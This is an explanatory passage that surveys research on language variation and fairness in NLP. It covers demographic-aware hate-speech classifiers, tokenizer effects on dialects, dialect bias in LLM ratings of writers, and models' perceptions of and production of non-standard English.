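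They used about 50,000 online comments that 11,143 people had labelled as hateful, not hateful or unclear. They randomly split the data into training and test sets 1,400 times and measured how much a simple classifier improved each time when given the labellers' demographic traits. It improved more when labellers agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test comments. When the researchers dropped the "unclear" label, most of the disagreement disappeared, and disagreement in the test set no longer made a difference to the improvement. These are correlations, and several of the conditions tend to occur together.

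Cai and Zafarani then built a classifier that uses demographic information mainly when the text leaves it unsure:

1. They train a classifier that sees only the text. It learns from each person's label and from the overall split of labels on each comment.
2. They freeze this classifier, so that later training cannot change it.
3. They train a second component, which receives the text and the labeller's traits and calculates a correction to the first classifier's scores.
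4. A gate decides how much of the correction to apply:

*final scores = text scores + α × correction, where α = σ((u − τ) / T)*

Here *u* is the text classifier's uncertainty, from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided). Half of the correction applies when *u* equals the threshold *τ*, and *T* sets how gradually the gate opens. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose *τ* is 0.6 and *T* is 0.1. If the text classifier gives a comment a 95% chance of being hateful, *u* is 0.29 and only 4% of the correction applies. If it gives a 55% chance, *u* is 0.99 and 98% applies.

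The researchers measured performance by AUC, the percentage chance that a classifier scores a random hateful example above a random non-hateful one. Random guessing would give 50. On the large dataset without the "unclear" label, the gated correction raised one text classifier's AUC from 87.07 to 87.39 and another's from 86.86 to 87.02. On a set of 1,500 comments chosen partly because people disagreed about them, the same two classifiers rose from 71.55 to 75.71 and from 71.68 to 73.73.

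The gains came mostly on comments where labellers disagreed or the text classifier was unsure. On comments where everyone agreed, the correction could make predictions worse. When the researchers shuffled the traits among labellers, the model became worse at telling which of two people had called a comment hateful, so the real traits carried some information. Describing the labeller in the prompt lowered AUC in five of six tests of three language models that had no training on the task.

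The larger gains on the smaller dataset need some caution, because it had only 262 labellers and the same people appeared in the training and test sets. A combination of traits such as age, gender and education may fit just one or two of them, so the model could have learned individual people's habits instead of differences between groups. On the large dataset, where all the test labellers were new to the model, the gains were at most about a third of a point.

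## Whether large language models treat speakers of different varieties fairly

A language model can be unfair to speakers of a variety in two ways. It can perform worse on their writing, as the part-of-speech taggers did on AAE and on text by younger authors. It can also judge the writers more harshly, for example by rating them as less intelligent. These problems can occur separately, so a model might summarise an AAE message correctly and still recommend its writer for a worse job.

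### Performance on different varieties

One possible cause of worse performance is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. "Doing" may be a single token, while "doin" may be split into "do" and "in", so the model has to learn what the pieces mean together.

Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, tested how much this matters using byte-pair encoding, the most common tokenization method in recent language models. It starts with single bytes (roughly, characters) and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. They varied the sample (medical abstracts, Wikipedia or Twitter), the vocabulary size (from 500 to 128,000 tokens) and the pre-tokenizer, a set of rules that divides text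 into word-like chunks before merging starts. Some pre-tokenizers separate digits from letters, for instance, so "b4" can never become a single token.

For each tokenizer, they trained a small BERT model with 110 million parameters and tested it on two types of task. In robust tasks, the right answer should not depend on the form of the language. For example, a program that judges whether two questions ask the same thing should give the same answer when "How do I hire an ethical hacker?" becomes "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?". In sensitive tasks, such as identifying a text's dialect or deciding whether two texts have the same author, the right answer does depend on form.

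The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the settings. The robust tasks include versions with typing errors and versions that a program rewrote using the grammar of five dialects, including AAE and Indian English.

| Setting | Robust tasks | Sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-tokenizer | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| GPT-2's pre-tokenizer | 76.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3's pre-tokenizer | 76.0 | 63.4 |
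| Vocabulary of 500 | 75.6 | 58.7 |
| Vocabulary of 32,000 | 76.6 | 63.2 |
| Vocabulary of 64,000 | 76.3 | 63.6 |
| Wikipedia sample | 76.1 | 62.8 |
| Twitter sample | 76.2 | 63.4 |

Wegmann and colleagues concluded that the best tokenizer depends on the type of task and that the pre-tokenizer matters most. The second conclusion rests largely on the models without a pre-tokenizer, because scores for the four pre-tokenizers tested differed by only 0.9 points on robust tasks and 2.0 on sensitive ones. A vocabulary of 64,000 was best for sensitive tasks and 32,000 for robust ones, in both cases by less than half a point.

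With GPT-2's pre-tokenizer and a vocabulary of 32,000, text rewritten into dialects lowered the score on robust tasks by 2.0 points, and typing errors lowered it by 13.3. Real dialect writing may be harder for a model because it also differs from standard English in spelling and vocabulary. Large models may also respond differently.

Eida, Dolan and colleagues found similarly modest losses in Arabic in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (September 2026). Llama 3.1, Jais 2 and NileChat (4 to 8 billion parameters) answered multiple-choice questions up to 3.9 percentage points less accurately when the questions contained several features of Sa'idi, a less prestigious Egyptian dialect, instead of those of the Cairo dialect. Not all of the differences were statistically significant.

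### Judgments about the writer

Sociolinguists have studied prejudice by playing recordings in different dialects or languages and asking listeners to rate the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this method to language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They gave the models tweets in AAE and standard English without naming the dialect, and compared how likely the models were to describe the writer with different adjectives. The models associated AAE with more negative adjectives, such as "dirty" and "lazy". Larger models and models trained on human feedback showed the same prejudice.

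Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether the prejudice grows when a model compares two texts directly. They presented the study at a conference on fairness in June 2026, but the models date from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one the paper calls "GPT-4.0-mini", presumably GPT-4o mini). They used 2,019 AAE tweets, each with a standard English version written by a crowd worker. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits in six opposing pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity, first on its own and then side by side with the other version.

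The main measure was Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size:

*d = average difference between the two versions' scores / standard deviation of those differences*

When the models rated tweets one at a time, they scored standard English higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Articulation had one of the largest effects, between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. For determination, the effect was below 0.2.

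With standard English and AAE side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes were 52% larger on average, and most of the gaps also grew in the other two models. The table gives some of the average side-by-side scores, with standard English first and AAE second.

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | "GPT-4.0-mini" | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
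| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.69 / 2.08 | 1.96 / 2.81 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

Side-by-side comparison did not consistently widen the gaps in two other Llama models. Kondapally and colleagues also state that naming the dialect in the prompt makes the bias worse. It did so for DeepSeek-V3 and "GPT-4.0-mini" in side-by-side ratings, but when DeepSeek-V3 and Llama rated tweets one at a time, they showed less bias with the label than without it.

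The tweets differ in spelling and punctuation as well as dialect. One begins "He up stairs right now", which follows the rules of AAE in leaving out "is". But it also has little punctuation and ends with "nite nite", where the standard version has "Night night". In the paper's example, both versions scored 3 for intelligence, but the AAE version scored 5 for incoherence and the standard version scored 2. Some of the gap in incoherence may come from spelling and punctuation, which vary among speakers of every dialect.

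Kondapally and colleagues chose side-by-side ratings because employers may use models to rank applicants. But applicants rarely write the same message in two dialects, and differences in what they say could make the effect of dialect smaller or harder to notice. The study gives good evidence that the form of a text affects how these models rate its writer's qualities, but it cannot show how often this would change a hiring decision.

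### Training a model to give equal scores

The researchers then tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama, which means training it further on a specific task. They trained it to give both versions of each tweet the score it had given the standard version when rating that version on its own.

This had mixed results. On single ratings, the effect size fell for about half of the traits. The paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements, but its results section reports that the gaps for both grew. On side-by-side ratings, the effect size fell for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and rose for the other eight. The paper gives the sizes of these changes only in a chart.

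Refusals make the comparison harder to interpret. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the standard ones when it saw them one at a time, often because of rules against judging individuals. After fine-tuning, it refused about 5% and 3%. The researchers excluded refusals, so the effect sizes before and after partly describe different tweets. They also tried telling the model not to let dialect influence its ratings, which reduced some gaps but gave less consistent results.

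Equal-score training, if it worked well, would teach a model to ignore variation. This is mostly compatible with the 2016 survey's call to model variation, because some tasks should be robust to dialect and others sensitive to it. Rating a writer's intelligence should be a robust task, since using AAE does not make anyone less intelligent, so equal scores are right. Identifying the dialect is a sensitive task, so a model that gave the same answer for both versions would be wrong.

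The same model may need to use information about AAE in some tasks and ignore it in others. It cannot treat AAE fairly without this information, because to recognise that two tweets mean the same thing, it has to interpret "finna" as "going to". Equal-score training only requires that the information not affect certain ratings. But fine-tuning can have side effects, and Kondapally and colleagues measured its effect on trait scores, not on how well the model understood AAE.

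Some tasks are hard to classify. Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge that most tasks depend on both content and form, since a spelling such as "cooool" helps a program identify sentiment. Politeness, one of the 12 traits, often depends on wording. When a crowd worker rewrites a tweet in standard English, the two versions should receive the same score if only the dialect changed, but not if the worker also made the tweet more polite. Someone who knows the variety well has to decide which happened.

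### Comparing models with human readers

Other judgments are legitimately about form. "See you 2morrow" is less formal than "See you tomorrow", and a model that rated them equally formal would miss part of their social meaning. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) tested whether models associate spellings with the same social meanings as people do.

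For one study, researchers wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word. In September 2023, 217 people born in the United Kingdom saw some of these pairs. They rated each tweet's formality and its writer's carefulness from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. On average, non-standard spelling lowered formality ratings from 66 to 22, carefulness ratings from 75 to 33 and estimated age from 33 to 22.

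The researchers then gave nearly the same instructions to 12 models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025 and since replaced by newer models. When they gave GPT-5 the tweets in pairs, its average ratings had a correlation of 0.845 with the human ones, where 1 would mean that both ranked the tweets in the same order.

This figure is less impressive than it looks. Nguyen and Rosseel also tried a crude program that gave every standard tweet 99 or 100 and every non-standard tweet 0 or 1. It had no information about what particular spellings suggest, but its correlation was still 0.717.

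A better test compares how much each spelling changes the rating. In the human ratings, formality fell by 60.5 points from "tomorrow" to "2morrow", but by only 41.0 from "certainly" to "certianly". To do well, a model must reproduce such differences as well as tell standard from non-standard spelling. Subtracting one rating from the other also removes much of the influence of the tweet's content. On these rating differences, the correlation was −0.059 for the crude program, 0.414 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.524 for GPT-5, and 0.579 for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest.

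In another check, the researchers replaced the non-standard spellings with invented ones, such as "biing" for "doing". GPT-5's correlation on the ordinary ratings remained high, at 0.796, but its correlation on the differences fell to about zero. Its original correlation of 0.524 on the differences therefore seems to reflect associations with the actual spellings.

It is unclear how high the correlation could go, because people disagree too. On average, the differences in one participant's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.39 for formality, 0.42 for carefulness and 0.25 for age. GPT-5's ratings were averages over about 20 runs, which removes much of the random variation that lowers an individual's score. Its higher figure therefore does not mean that it judged spelling better than a typical person.

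The next table shows how many points each type of spelling took off the average rating.

| Spelling | Formality, people | Formality, GPT-5 | Carefulness, people | Carefulness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped g ("doin") | 47.5 | 42.4 | 41.0 | 53.1 |
| Numbers ("2morrow") | 55.6 | 48.8 | 34.4 | 61.8 |
| Swapped letters ("certianly") | 29.7 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 72.0 |
| Omitted vowels ("wknd") | 48.8 | 35.8 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

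Like the human readers, GPT-5 treated swapped letters mainly as a sign of carelessness. But it judged every type of spelling as less careful than people did, especially spellings with numbers, which people tended to see as informal more than careless.

GPT-5 also separated standard from non-standard spellings much more sharply than people did, and most of its formality and carefulness ratings were multiples of five. The standard deviation of the carefulness ratings for a given tweet averaged 4.0 for GPT-5 and 18.2 for people. Some of this difference is expected, since the researchers asked one model repeatedly but many different people. It could still matter to an applicant who writes "2morrow" to several employers. Some human readers may not mind the spelling, but if all the employers use the same model, the applicant may get the same harsh rating from each.

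The study, which used tweets that differ in only one word, also supports the finding about side-by-side comparison. Standard spellings scored 6.3 points higher for formality when GPT-4o rated tweets singly and 24.6 points higher when it rated them in pairs. Nguyen and Rosseel balanced the order of the tweets, so position is unlikely to explain the increase.

A closer match with human ratings would not necessarily make a model fairer, because human readers have prejudices. Nguyen and Rosseel leave open whether models should reproduce these associations. The answer probably depends on how the model is used. A writing assistant could reasonably warn someone that readers may find "certianly" careless, but a program that screens job applications should not mark anyone down for it without a good reason.

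### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

Performance on a variety includes writing in it as well as understanding it. In *DiaLLM* (July 2026), Painter, Srirag and colleagues found that a model can understand a variety without writing in it. Before any adaptation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.1% at identifying sentiment in Australian, British and Indian English, but its output contained almost no dialect features. Painter and colleagues think speakers should have the option of replies in their own variety, but not that every speaker needs them.

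They adapted Llama, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B in three stages:

1. They trained the models on about 20 million tokens of text from 18 varieties of English.
2. They fine-tuned them on answers that a program had rewritten by rule in Australian, Indian or Northern British English.
3. They trained them to prefer dialect answers, comparing three methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of dialect and standard answers. The other two, GRPO and GSPO, reward the model for using dialect features and preserving the meaning, with 80% of the weight on the features.

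Dialect features appeared mainly after the second stage. For each variety, two people then compared Llama's answers without knowing which version had produced them. They judged the fine-tuned version more dialectal than the ordinary one in 84% of comparisons, excluding ties, for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English.

The third stage changed how Llama wrote but had little effect on how well it understood. After fine-tuning for Indian English, its sentiment score was 81.5%, and after the third stage it was between 81.0% and 82.6%, depending on the method. But when the judges chose the most dialectal of three answers, DPO received half of the votes for Indian English and 52% for Northern British English.

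The program that calculated the reward found the most dialect features in GRPO's answers, but the human judges found those answers the least dialectal. One answer from Qwen, trained with GRPO, refers to decisions that "align with me core values", which puts a Northern British "me" in a corporate phrase. A model can evidently use features of a dialect without sounding like its speakers. The human evidence is limited, since it covers only Llama and the judges often disagreed, especially about Australian English.

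*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 continued Reddit posts and YouTube captions from lower- and upper-status communities. The models adapted only slightly, and they often exaggerated the differences when the prompt stated the writer's status. The researchers inferred status from topics such as frugality and golf, and their finding that models imitate upper-status style better comes from a test of Gemma alone.
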